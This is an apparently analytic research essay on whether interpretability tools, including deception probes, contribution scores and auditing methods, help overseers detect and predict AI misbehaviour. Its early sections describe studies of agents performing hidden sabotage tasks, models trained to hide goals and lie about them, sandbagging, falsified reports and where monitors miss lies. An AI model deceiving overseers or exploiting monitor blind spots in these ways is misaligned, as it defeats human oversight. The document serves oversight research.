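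They tested the probes on nine models working as agents in simulated environments. In some runs, they told the agent to carry out a hidden side task along with its normal work. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probe AUROCs were 0.987 in one environment and 0.980 in the other. The strongest text monitors, language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976. When both were set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. The probes did far worse on the smallest models.

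A harder test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The visible text alone doesn't distinguish such a lie from another model's honest denial of the same goal. The probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths. Seven of the eight models came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), whose own two probes had reached only about 0.75 on them.

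However, a simpler method did about as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and measured how likely it was to admit a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for their most flexible probe. The test also excluded lies that a monitor had not already detected in the models' reasoning.

They argue that the probe did not really fail on the maths model, because that model may not have believed it had a hidden goal. When they put an example of its underperformance in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. That is reasonable evidence, but an overseer could use the same argument to excuse almost any missed lie.

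In another case, a model steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. At a 2% false-alarm rate on honest denials, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right to flag so few of those denials, but an overseer who tested only the free version would have missed the goal.

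A false-alarm rate of 2% is also high if lies are rare. If one denial in 1,000 is a lie, the overseer gets about 20 false alarms per 1,000 denials and probably catches the one lie. Lowering the rate can mean missing many more lies. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification when it flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it flagged 1%. Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Cooney and colleagues found a calibration error in the code for a well-known deception probe, and correcting it cut the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

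### When it is enough that the information is present

Suppose the server agent's activity contains two numbers, h₁ for whether the disk is full and h₂ for whether the log records a mistake, and its score for deleting the log is 10h₁. A probe that reads h₂ detects the mistake every time. But the gradient with respect to h₂, the effect of ablating it and its contribution to the score are all 0, because the score doesn't depend on h₂. The probe shows that the agent had registered the mistake when it deleted the log, but not that the mistake affected its decision.

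Real probes have the same limitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that later layers may never use the information a probe finds, and that a probe may instead detect something that tends to accompany that information. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately read properties that the model did not need for its task. Ablation can test whether a model uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues ablated the information that probes had found, and that a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much that information mattered to the task.

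It can also be unclear what a probe has found. If the model is told to give the true answer in every training example, a probe for truth and a probe for the requested answer have identical labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that they are then the same probe. If the model is later told to lie and the probe scores 0.1 as a detector of truth, it scores 0.9 as a detector of the requested answer. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth.

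Evidence that the information was present in the model is enough if the overseer only needs to rule out ignorance. If the coding model reports that its tests passed, but a reliable probe shows that it had registered the failure, it didn't misread the log. This doesn't show a belief in the behavioural sense, which requires the model to act on the information, but it would justify checking the rest of the model's work.

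It is also enough for deciding which runs to investigate. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope for lie detectors, since even a detector of general misbehaviour would help. Their strong hope is to support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence, which they consider far beyond current methods.

Even the weak hope requires the signal to keep accompanying deception wherever the overseer uses the probe. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran two existing deception probes on harmless sarcasm, actors rehearsing lines and translations of deceptive sentences, and often got high rates of false alarms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception after the fact would have improved it by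 0.108. An overseer who doesn't know which type to expect can't make that choice. If a model doesn't use the signal, further training could also remove it without making the model more honest.

### How strong the evidence of scheming is

Much of the evidence that models scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers don't want, comes from behaviour in staged scenarios. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers thought the chimpanzee Nim was producing sentences until Herb Terrace reviewed the recordings and found that trainers had unconsciously prompted his signs.

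Summerfield and colleagues criticise scheming research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, using vague theory and describing models in mental terms that the results don't justify. In one well-known study, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did, which may show only that models follow instructions. In other studies, a model wavers between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a model wavering between a dessert it was told to recommend and another it was told is better, which nobody would see as a threat to humanity.

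Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a model does, what effects this has, and why it happens. They say claims about intent require the third kind, which means changing something and ruling out other explanations. They cite experiments in which removing the refusal direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests but barely affected their general abilities. They also accept as evidence behaviour that consistently fits an objective as incentives change, so an overseer could meet their standard by asking what would change the output.

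One researcher whose experiments Summerfield and colleagues criticised agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need controls. But he argued that one sufficiently sophisticated act can show that a model is capable of scheming, and that one violation refutes the claim that it always follows its rules. He also defended the use of mental terms. Summerfield and colleagues had compared models to actors, whose roles reveal little about their own desires. He replied that users mostly deal with one role, the default assistant, so what that character wants matters whether or not the network behind it wants anything.

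Others worry that waiting for strong evidence could mean acting too late, as happened with tobacco. Summerfield and colleagues reply that high stakes shouldn't change how researchers judge the evidence. Gupta and colleagues agree, but think evidence of behaviour alone can justify monitoring and further investigation. An overseer could therefore start reviewing all the server agent's deletions after one suspicious case, without first establishing that the agent meant to hide its mistake.

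## Whether contribution scores can predict a change in the output

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that for neural networks and other flexible models, inferring behaviour from popular contribution scores can be no better than random guessing. Defenders of sensitivity explanations can cite this proof when they deny that such inferences are reliable. For example, if a contribution method gives the full disk most of the credit for the deletion, an overseer may well conclude that the agent would be less likely to delete the log if the disk were slightly emptier. If such inferences were reliable, contribution explanations would also show how a model behaves in changed circumstances, and there would be little need for sensitivity explanations.

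### What a rule based on scores can guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test, meaning a decision between two claims about a model. For example, the user may want to know whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output. The user decides by applying a rule to the scores, such as "if the score is positive, an increase raises the output". The rule may involve chance.

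A good rule recognises rises when the output would rise and falls when it would fall. What counts here is how often it does each for the model on which it does worst, since the user doesn't know which model they have. A weighted coin that comes up "rise" 70% of the time recognises 70% of rises and 30% of falls. These rates add up to 100% for any coin, so a rule is guaranteed to beat guessing only if its worst-case rates add up to more than that. (Statisticians call the two rates the sensitivity and specificity of a test, which has nothing to do with sensitivity explanations.)

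The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies two axioms, completeness and linearity. Linearity requires that if a model is the sum of two smaller models, its scores are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both axioms.

It also needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the small region around the input that the user is asking about. Second, the class of models the user might be facing must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour further away. Linear models don't meet this second condition, because they have the same slope everywhere. Neural networks meet it easily, since their slope can change between the baseline and the input.

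Under these conditions, no rule that relies on the scores has worst-case rates that add up to more than 100%. Some rules may still do well on many models, but a user who knows only that the model is a neural network has no guarantee of doing better than flipping the coin.

### Two models with the same score

We can see why by comparing two models that each take a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The straight model is f(z) = z. The peaked model rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.5 at z = 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at the input.

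| | Straight model | Peaked model |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, z = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at z = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Output at the input, z = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output after a small increase, z = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Contribution of z | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at the input | 1 | −1 |

Because z is the only feature, completeness requires its score to be the whole gap of 1 in both models. Integrated gradients computes this score by averaging the slopes along the path. In the peaked model, the slope is 3 over half the path and −1 over the other half, so the average is 1.

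A rule based on the score therefore gets the same input for both models, so it must predict "rise" with the same probability p for each. Its prediction is correct for the straight model with probability p and for the peaked model with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they do for the coin.

Linearity extends this to models with many features. Suppose a model's output is the sum of one part that depends only on the disk and another that depends only on the mistake. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a method is complete and gives 0 to features a model ignores, it must assign a one-feature model's whole gap to that feature. Linearity then lets us add the scores for the two parts. If each part is either straight or peaked, there are four possible models, all of which give the disk and the mistake a score of 1 each. Yet the four models cover every combination of rising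 and falling. With 20 features, more than a million models would share the same scores.

Real models don't split into one part per feature, but linearity lets us extend the argument to them. Take any model, however its features interact, and add a correction that depends only on the disk and is −5 at the baseline and 0 everywhere near the input. By linearity, this raises the disk's score by 5 without changing the model's behavior near the input. With one such correction for each feature, we can give the model any scores we like and still leave that behavior unchanged. This step requires both assumptions. There must be room between the input's surroundings and the baseline for the correction to change, and the corrected model must still be one that the user might have been facing.

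The same argument shows that an overseer who knows everything about the model's response to small changes in the input still can't work out the contribution scores, because any behaviour near the input is compatible with any scores. For models this flexible, neither kind of explanation can replace the other.

### Advice to a loan applicant, and features that shouldn't matter

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their result to two tasks for which people often use attributions. One is recourse, or finding a change that would get someone a better decision. Suppose a bank's model raises an applicant's rating for the first few credit cards and lowers it for each card after that. An applicant with six cards may be past the point where another card would help but still have a higher rating than with none, so the cards make a positive contribution. If the bank relied on that contribution to recommend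 a seventh card, opening it would lower the applicant's rating.

The other task is identifying spurious features, which a model shouldn't rely on. For instance, a model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays shouldn't use the label that shows which hospital took the picture. If the model ignores the label, integrated gradients gives the label a score of 0. But the score can also be 0 when the model uses the label heavily, because the output can rise and then fall back to its starting value between the baseline and the input.

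A nonzero score is more useful. If the baseline is a fixed reference input, a nonzero score proves that the output depends on the feature for at least some inputs. A rule that flags a model only when the score is nonzero will therefore never flag a model that ignores the feature, but in the worst case it will miss every model that relies on it. A nonzero score also doesn't show that the feature matters near the actual input. Both inputs of Model A scored 1/2, although small changes to them didn't change the output.

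### How typical the worst case is

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often users would meet that case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They reported the results as ROC curves, which plot the share of true cases a rule catches against the share of other cases it wrongly flags as the threshold varies. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and SHAP and integrated gradients often stayed close to it. The paper gives only the curves, with no single number for how far each method was from guessing.

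How often the scores fail also depends on which models one considers typical, and for polynomials this choice makes a large difference.

One example is a polynomial of degree 10 in one feature, z, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. If we write the polynomial in powers of z and draw each coefficient independently from the same bell curve, the score has the same sign as the slope at the input about 85% of the time, because every coefficient affects both in the same direction. If we instead write it in powers of (z − 1) and draw the coefficients the same way, we still get a polynomial of degree 10, but the signs agree only about 60% of the time. The slope at the input is then just one of the ten coefficients that make up the score, and agreement falls towards 50% as the degree grows. An average over one family of models is therefore weak evidence about trained networks unless there is some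 reason to think that training produces models like those in the family.

### What the gradient does better

The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It is 1 for the straight model and −1 for the peaked one, and in both cases it correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, so it is the obvious choice for questions about tiny changes.

The gradient may be accurate only for very small changes. For example, f(z) = z − 0.01·sin(1000(z − 1)) is the straight model with a ripple too fine to show on most graphs. Its gradient at z = 1 is −9. An overseer who extended that slope to z = 1.1 would predict a fall of 0.9, but the output actually rises by about 0.1. The contribution score, about 0.99, gives a much better idea of what happens here.

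Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about this weakness in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They consider all the functions the model could be, given its prediction at one input. They call an explanation informative only if it rules out enough of these functions to make the remaining set less complex, as measured by how well functions in the set can fit random labels. If we know only that the model is differentiable, its gradient is not informative, because we can change any differentiable function in a tiny region around the input to give it any gradient there, without changing it elsewhere. Knowing the gradient therefore doesn't narrow down the model's behaviour at other inputs.

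Counterfactual examples fail in the same setting, and SHAP fails for decision trees of unlimited depth. This weakens the case for sensitivity explanations as a general replacement. A gradient or a counterfactual example correctly describes the effect of one small change or one altered input, but if the model is flexible enough, it supports no conclusion about other changes or inputs.

### Asking the model directly

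Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task concretely and then querying the model. A user who wants to know whether a slightly emptier disk would stop the deletion can run the agent with slightly emptier disks and count the deletions. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once the task is clear, repeated evaluations of this kind can outperform many complex attribution methods.

The number of queries needed depends on the question. If an overseer wants to know whether a feature matters anywhere near the input, and 1% of nearby inputs would show that it does, 300 random queries have a 95% chance of including at least one of those inputs. Rarer effects require more queries. A small classifier can answer 20,000 queries in moments, but an agent that takes ten minutes per run would need more than four months to answer the same number one at a time.

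Querying the model directly doesn't help when the overseer can't reproduce the conditions in question, as with high-stakes work. But the theorem gives no reason to trust contribution scores instead, since it shows that they aren't guaranteed to predict the effects of even small changes that anyone could test.

### Removing groups of features

Defenders of contribution explanations may object to testing them with small changes around the input. Contributions measure a distance from the baseline, so a fairer test would be whether they predict the change in output when features return to the baseline. Ancona and colleagues studied this question using a property they call Sensitivity-n. A method has it if, for every group of n features, the group's scores add up to the change in output when the group is removed. Completeness is the case where the group contains every feature. Scoring each feature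 by the effect of removing it alone satisfies the case n = 1 by definition.

They prove that the methods they compared satisfy this for every n only if the model behaves linearly. This is because a model with N features has 2ᴺ − 1 groups of features whose removal the scores must predict, but only N scores. For Model A, each score would have to be 0 to match the effect of removing a single input, but the two would have to add up to 1 to match the effect of removing both.

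A method can fail to match every removal exactly and still predict most of them well, so Ancona and colleagues measured how well each method predicted them. They used networks that classify handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. For each input, they removed 100 random groups of features of a given size and calculated the correlation between each group's total score and the change in output. They averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset and tried group sizes from one feature to about 80% of all features.

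Removing one feature at a time was best at finding the few most important features, but its predictions got steadily worse as the groups of removed features grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better at capturing the joint effects of many features. In one picture of a digit, removing the pixels ranked highest by the one-at-a-time method changed the output more at first, but after about 20 removals, the pixels chosen by integrated gradients changed it more.

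On a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods gave the same scores and predicted the effects of removing almost any number of words extremely well. Each word contributed to the output almost independently of the others, so the network behaved almost linearly. On Inception V3, a much larger image network, the methods based on gradients often got even the sign of an effect wrong. Contribution scores can therefore predict the effects of removals, but they do so best in simple models, where the overseer has little need to choose between the two kinds of explanation.

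### Whether the theorem asks too much

One reply to Bilodeau and colleagues is that trained networks aren't arbitrary functions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau take the result to mean that if the assumptions are too general, one cannot conclude from a large positive score that a feature matters to the prediction. More specific assumptions sometimes allow that conclusion. Suppose the overseer knows that a one-feature model's slope changes by at most 1 per unit of z between z = 0 and z = 1. The score for z is the average slope over this interval, so the slope at the input can differ from it by at most 1/2. A score of 1 would then guarantee a slope between 0.5 and 1.5, and a small increase in z would raise the output. This guarantee doesn't cover the peaked model, because its slope jumps from 3 to −1 at a single point.

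Günther and colleagues similarly prove that gradients become informative for functions with limited slopes and curvature, counterfactual examples for functions whose output can't change faster than a known rate, and SHAP for shallow decision trees. A developer could also report that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input, which would make the explanation informative without assumptions about the rest of the model.

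An overseer can check whether a network that rates loan applications on a few features is this smooth by querying it densely, but would have to assume it for a language model. The models that worry overseers most behave normally until some circumstance triggers an abrupt change, which smoothness would rule out. The worst case may be rare among networks in general but common among the ones an overseer is looking for.

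Another reply is that the theorem tests contribution scores on a question they were never meant to answer. A hiker who has climbed 1,000 metres since breakfast may now be walking downhill, but that doesn't make the 1,000 metres a failed prediction. The investment example of Ancona and colleagues illustrates this too. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) generalise the point in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They regard an explanation as a statistic of a complicated function, just as an average is a statistic of a set of numbers, and complain that research papers scarcely discuss how these statistics relate to questions people have.

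This reply is correct, but anyone who gives it concedes the point to the defenders of sensitivity. Users do read the scores as advice about what to change. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that the game theory behind Shapley values doesn't match the uses people propose for them, and cautions against using them outside narrow settings where their meaning is clear. Attempts to fix the mismatch tend to add extra information. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) chooses the baseline so that the scores describe the difference between an input and its counterfactuals, but it still adds a separate "trend" for each feature to show which way to change it.

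An overseer who only wants to know whether concealment helped produce the deletion can still use contribution scores, because the theorem doesn't affect that use. But the overseer can't expect the same scores to predict what the agent would do if the disk were emptier.

### What would settle it for language models

Whether contribution scores can predict changes in a trained language model's output has to be tested, since no one can say in advance how smooth the model is. A fair test would collect the scores, write down the predictions they imply, then make the changes and compare the results with the predictions. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does part of this by measuring infidelity, the error when attributions are used to predict how the output changes under random alterations of the input. But such a test can go wrong in several ways.

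The scores may measure something different from what the test measures. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out that a language model's own earlier words become inputs for its later ones. Asked to translate "The dog is black" into French, a model writes "Le chien est noir". Much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est" if every earlier word can receive credit, but most of it goes to "black" if only the prompt can. On 120 factual questions, the model's own words received 29% of the attribution and the question only 25%. The question's share was low because credit was divided among a wider set of words, so it doesn't show that the question hardly mattered.

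Nguyen therefore proposes that a test should alter only the words that could receive credit, hold everything else fixed and measure the quantity that the scores divide among those words. To test scores for a whole answer, the tester alters the prompt and recalculates the probability of the original answer. Letting the model write a new answer would measure a different quantity. An overseer of the server agent usually wants to know what the agent would do if it responded anew, so they would need scores for that rather than for the probability of the text it originally wrote.

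The amount of text left in place can also distort the comparison. In one common test, each word's score sets the probability of keeping it. A method that gives most words a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of the prompt, while one that gives them 0.3 keeps about 30%. The output will change less in the first case simply because more of the prompt remains. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of text.

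Early results on language models are mixed. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, trained a module to imitate the effect of adding or removing a suggestion in the prompt by editing the model's internal activity at each word. They compared integrated gradients scores for ten of these edits per response with the measured effects of ablating them, and found median rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.68 in two models. Ranking the edits by size alone gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53. But the ten edits included the five with the highest scores, which makes a correlation easier to find. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features* (2026) tested SHAP scores on 100 pairs of texts that differed by a known change. The scores identified the affected internal features fairly well when the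 change inserted something (AUROC 0.79), but hardly better than chance when it removed something (0.52).

Both experiments measure the effect of removing or inserting something, and contribution scores are better suited to that than to the small changes in the theorem. A more decisive experiment would fix a practical question beforehand, such as whether a given change to the prompt makes the agent at least 10 percentage points less likely to delete the log. It would include changes of several sizes and models trained to misbehave only in particular circumstances. It would also use the same amount of computation for contribution scores, gradients and direct queries.

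Contribution scores can cover a long prompt in fewer calculations than direct testing. Testing every word of a 1,000-word prompt by removing it takes 1,000 runs, or many more if the output is partly random. Integrated gradients scores every word at once with at most a few hundred gradient calculations. Even if its scores predict changes only moderately well, an overseer could use them to choose 20 words and use the remaining runs to test those.

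## Which internal tools help an auditor predict a model's decisions

An auditor is a person or AI agent that investigates a model on an overseer's behalf. After seeing a model make ten decisions, an auditor may need to predict the eleventh. Two groups have measured whether looking inside the model makes such predictions more accurate. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained small models to follow known rules. Gradients and relevance patching (RelP) helped a little, but more elaborate tools didn't. Karvonen and colleagues, whose prompt edits exposed Gemma's mistake about a random-number function, studied behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model, and none of their three tools helped.

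### Keeping the model's own explanation out of the comparison

Suppose an auditor uses an internal tool and discovers that a model approves requests only when logging is off. If asking the model would have revealed this, the auditor didn't need the tool. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder, meaning that an apparent gain from a tool may come from information the auditor would have gotten from questions alone.

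They also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the examples the auditor has seen, V the model's own explanation, and W the tool's output. For the best possible predictor,

accuracy with W − accuracy without W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If I is 0, the tool can't improve accuracy at all. If I is 0.02, measured in natural units, it can add at most 10 percentage points. Real auditors aren't ideal predictors, though, so a tool might still help them by pointing to a pattern they had missed in the examples.

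Zhong and colleagues controlled what could be learned from the models by training 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, to make yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or possible policy violations. Each input describes ten fields, such as a car's colour, price and horsepower. Each model follows its own randomly generated decision tree, which checks one to four of those fields. A policy tree might check whether oversight is low, then whether logging is off, then whether the estimated risk is above 70.

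A third of the models learned only to give decisions. Another third also learned to explain each decision using the true rule. The rest learned to give the correct decision with a false explanation, taken from a second tree that shared no fields with the true one.

For each model, GPT-5.1 read ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage of those 90 decisions that the auditor predicted correctly, averaged over the models of each kind.

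| What the auditor saw besides the ten examples | Models with no explanation | Models with faithful explanations | Models with misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP scores | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient scores | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
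| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activity as learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then label these features in words. The logit lens shows which words the model would favour if it stopped at an earlier layer. Circuit tracing produces attribution graphs.

### Four more correct decisions in ninety

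For models with no explanation, RelP raised accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7%, or about four more correct decisions in 90. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either side of each average. RelP's lead over the examples alone is larger than that margin, but its 1.8-point lead over the plain gradient isn't.

The model's own explanation was the best aid when it was faithful, but worse than no aid when it was misleading. An auditor usually doesn't know whether the explanation is faithful. RelP scores 2.4 points lower than a faithful explanation and 5.6 points higher than a misleading one, so it is the safer choice unless the explanation is much more likely to be faithful than misleading.

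A simple program with no access to the models' internals did almost as well as RelP. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that didn't fit the ten examples, and predicted by a vote among the rest. Its accuracy was 77.1% for models with no explanation and 78.5% for those with misleading ones. The program had an advantage real auditors lack, since it assumed the rule was a decision tree. But its success shows that GPT-5.1 hadn't used all the information in the examples, so some of RelP's gain may have come from drawing attention to patterns that were already visible.

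RelP was more useful for finding which fields mattered. Zhong and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which combines the share of named fields that were correct with the share of correct fields that the auditor named. RelP raised it from 61.6% to 78.4%. Its advantage grew from 6 points for rules with one field to 23 points for rules with four. But accuracy on the four-field rules was only 60.8% with RelP and 57.2% without it. A four-field tree contains 15 checks, so an auditor who knows the fields still has to work out what the thresholds are and how the fields combine.

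RelP also helped more when there were fewer examples. With three examples instead of ten, its lead in accuracy was about 10 points for models that gave no explanation or a misleading one.

### What a field is, and whether it matters

To find out why the other tools added so little, Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores each tool gave to five fields in 80 of the car models. Scores can vary because some fields always score higher than others, because a field has a different value (leather or cloth seats, for example), or because the model's rule uses the field. Only the last of these helps an auditor find the rule. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores each factor explained, adding the factors in that order.

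| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, rare features favoured | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

In one sparse autoencoder method, a car's condition appeared in the feature labels about 110 times per input when the model ignored condition and about 123 times when its rule used it. Colour never appeared in the labels. An auditor relying on these labels would conclude that condition mattered and colour didn't, whatever the rule. RelP's average score rose from 2.5 to 9.0 for condition and from 1.8 to 10.0 for colour when the rule used that attribute.

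Probes have the same problem when they find information a model doesn't use. The small models represent a car's condition even when it has no effect on their decisions. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the tools detect what the model represents, while gradients and RelP track how it uses that information.

Even RelP could be wrong about a single decision. One model accepted cars that got about 32 miles per gallon or less and considered nothing else. For a car with 35 miles per gallon, which the model rejected, RelP gave fuel economy the highest score, 43.1, followed by horsepower at 17.0. But for a car with 30 miles per gallon, which the model accepted, RelP scored price at 6.5, horsepower at 6.0, year at 5.5 and fuel economy at only 2.5. An overseer who had only that decision to explain would have concluded that price mattered most. Averaging over ten cars corrected the error,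 giving fuel economy 20.7 and horsepower 9.8.

### Whether RelP's success favours sensitivity

Both successful methods use gradients, but one of them, RelP, takes its rules from relevance propagation, a contribution method. The results therefore don't clearly favor sensitivity explanations. Whether RelP's scores in *Pando* are contributions depends on how Zhong and colleagues calculated them.

Zhong and colleagues start with the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". They run a backward pass from that difference, as they would to compute a gradient, but replace some of the usual calculations with relevance-propagation rules. This gives a list of numbers for each piece of text. They take the size of each list and add up the sizes for all the text in a field. In their released code, they describe the results as gradients computed under relevance-propagation rules.

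Sizes can't be negative, so a field that pushes towards "yes" can get the same score as one that pushes towards "no". The scores therefore don't satisfy completeness, and an auditor can't use them to work out how much of a decision each field produced. RelP in *Pando* is best understood as a sensitivity score calculated with the arithmetic of a contribution method.

RelP's success is also consistent with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because the theorem covers only complete scores and *Pando* contains only short rules in a known format.

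RelP's advantage over the gradient is less certain than its advantage over the other tools. When Zhong and colleagues varied the format of the car descriptions used in training, RelP was more accurate in five of the nine combinations of format and explanation, and the gradient in the other four. The scores themselves are stronger evidence for RelP, because whether the rule used a field explained far more of the variation in RelP's scores than in the gradient's.

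Circuit tracing is closer to a true contribution method, but it had the lowest average for models with no explanation. The low score may not count against contribution explanations, because the auditor received each graph as a very long text, which Zhong and colleagues cut to about 200,000 tokens (pieces of words). They left circuit tracing out of the analysis of variance, so we can't tell whether the graphs lacked the relevant information or GPT-5.1 failed to find it. A sparse autoencoder method that ranked its features by gradient did no better than the examples alone, so using gradients wasn't enough for success either.

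The test's design also favours sensitivity. A field counts as relevant if changing its value while holding the other fields fixed changes the decision more than 1% of the time. Auditors then predict decisions on new inputs. Like counterfactual simulatability, the test gives a tool no credit for distinguishing two models that always make the same decisions through different internal processes. *Pando* can therefore show which tools help answer questions about changed inputs without establishing whether overseers should ask those questions.

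### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues built an automated method, CHIVE, to find and explain unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations, most of them real chats with a chatbot. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 looks for odd behaviour in them. Claude then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause, and a separate judge checks whether the experiments support the explanation. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

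One of these investigations traced Gemma's random-number mistake to the parameter names. In another, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch. The user didn't name a channel, but Gemma looked up one called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. When the investigators changed the default, Gemma stopped choosing "xqc".

Karvonen and colleagues used the experiments to test tools for reading a model's activity. Each test item was a claim that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they took true claims from edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false claims from edits that had changed it by at most 15. An AI predictor read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also consult one of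 three tools up to five times:

- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activity at a chosen word in ordinary prose;
- a sparse autoencoder with labelled features.

The table shows the AUROC of three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
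|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but it found no improvement.

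### Descriptions without causes

The tools did affect the predictors' reasoning. In the random-number case, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as ["likely generating a random integer between min and max"]. Karvonen and colleagues report that this helped the predictor identify the parameter names as the cause. In the Twitch case, the predictor correctly suspected the default setting when it worked without the tool. With the tool, which produced descriptions of famous streamers, it concluded that Gemma had picked "xqc" because he is one, and lowered its estimate that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

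The tools tended to push predictions towards "this edit will have no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect. Such gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model check them for 479 claims where the edit mattered. For only three claims (0.6%) did it find an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour. Checking every word of the conversations, instead of only the words the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

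Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the claims where the edit mattered and 30% of those where it didn't, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation. If Gemma misreads a function with parameters called "max" and "min", an auditor can already see the names and the mistake. The auditor needs to know whether the names led to the mistake, and a description that contains both doesn't show this.

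Some researchers value these tools mainly as a source of hypotheses to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of an odd behaviour. In one, a model ignored a faulty calculator result and answered a sum correctly because it had already worked out the answer itself. The researchers described only the behaviours to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. In every case, each model included the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases is a small sample, but the results suggest an auditor may often get similar hypotheses by asking a capable model to guess.

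### Why similar tools helped with implanted quirks

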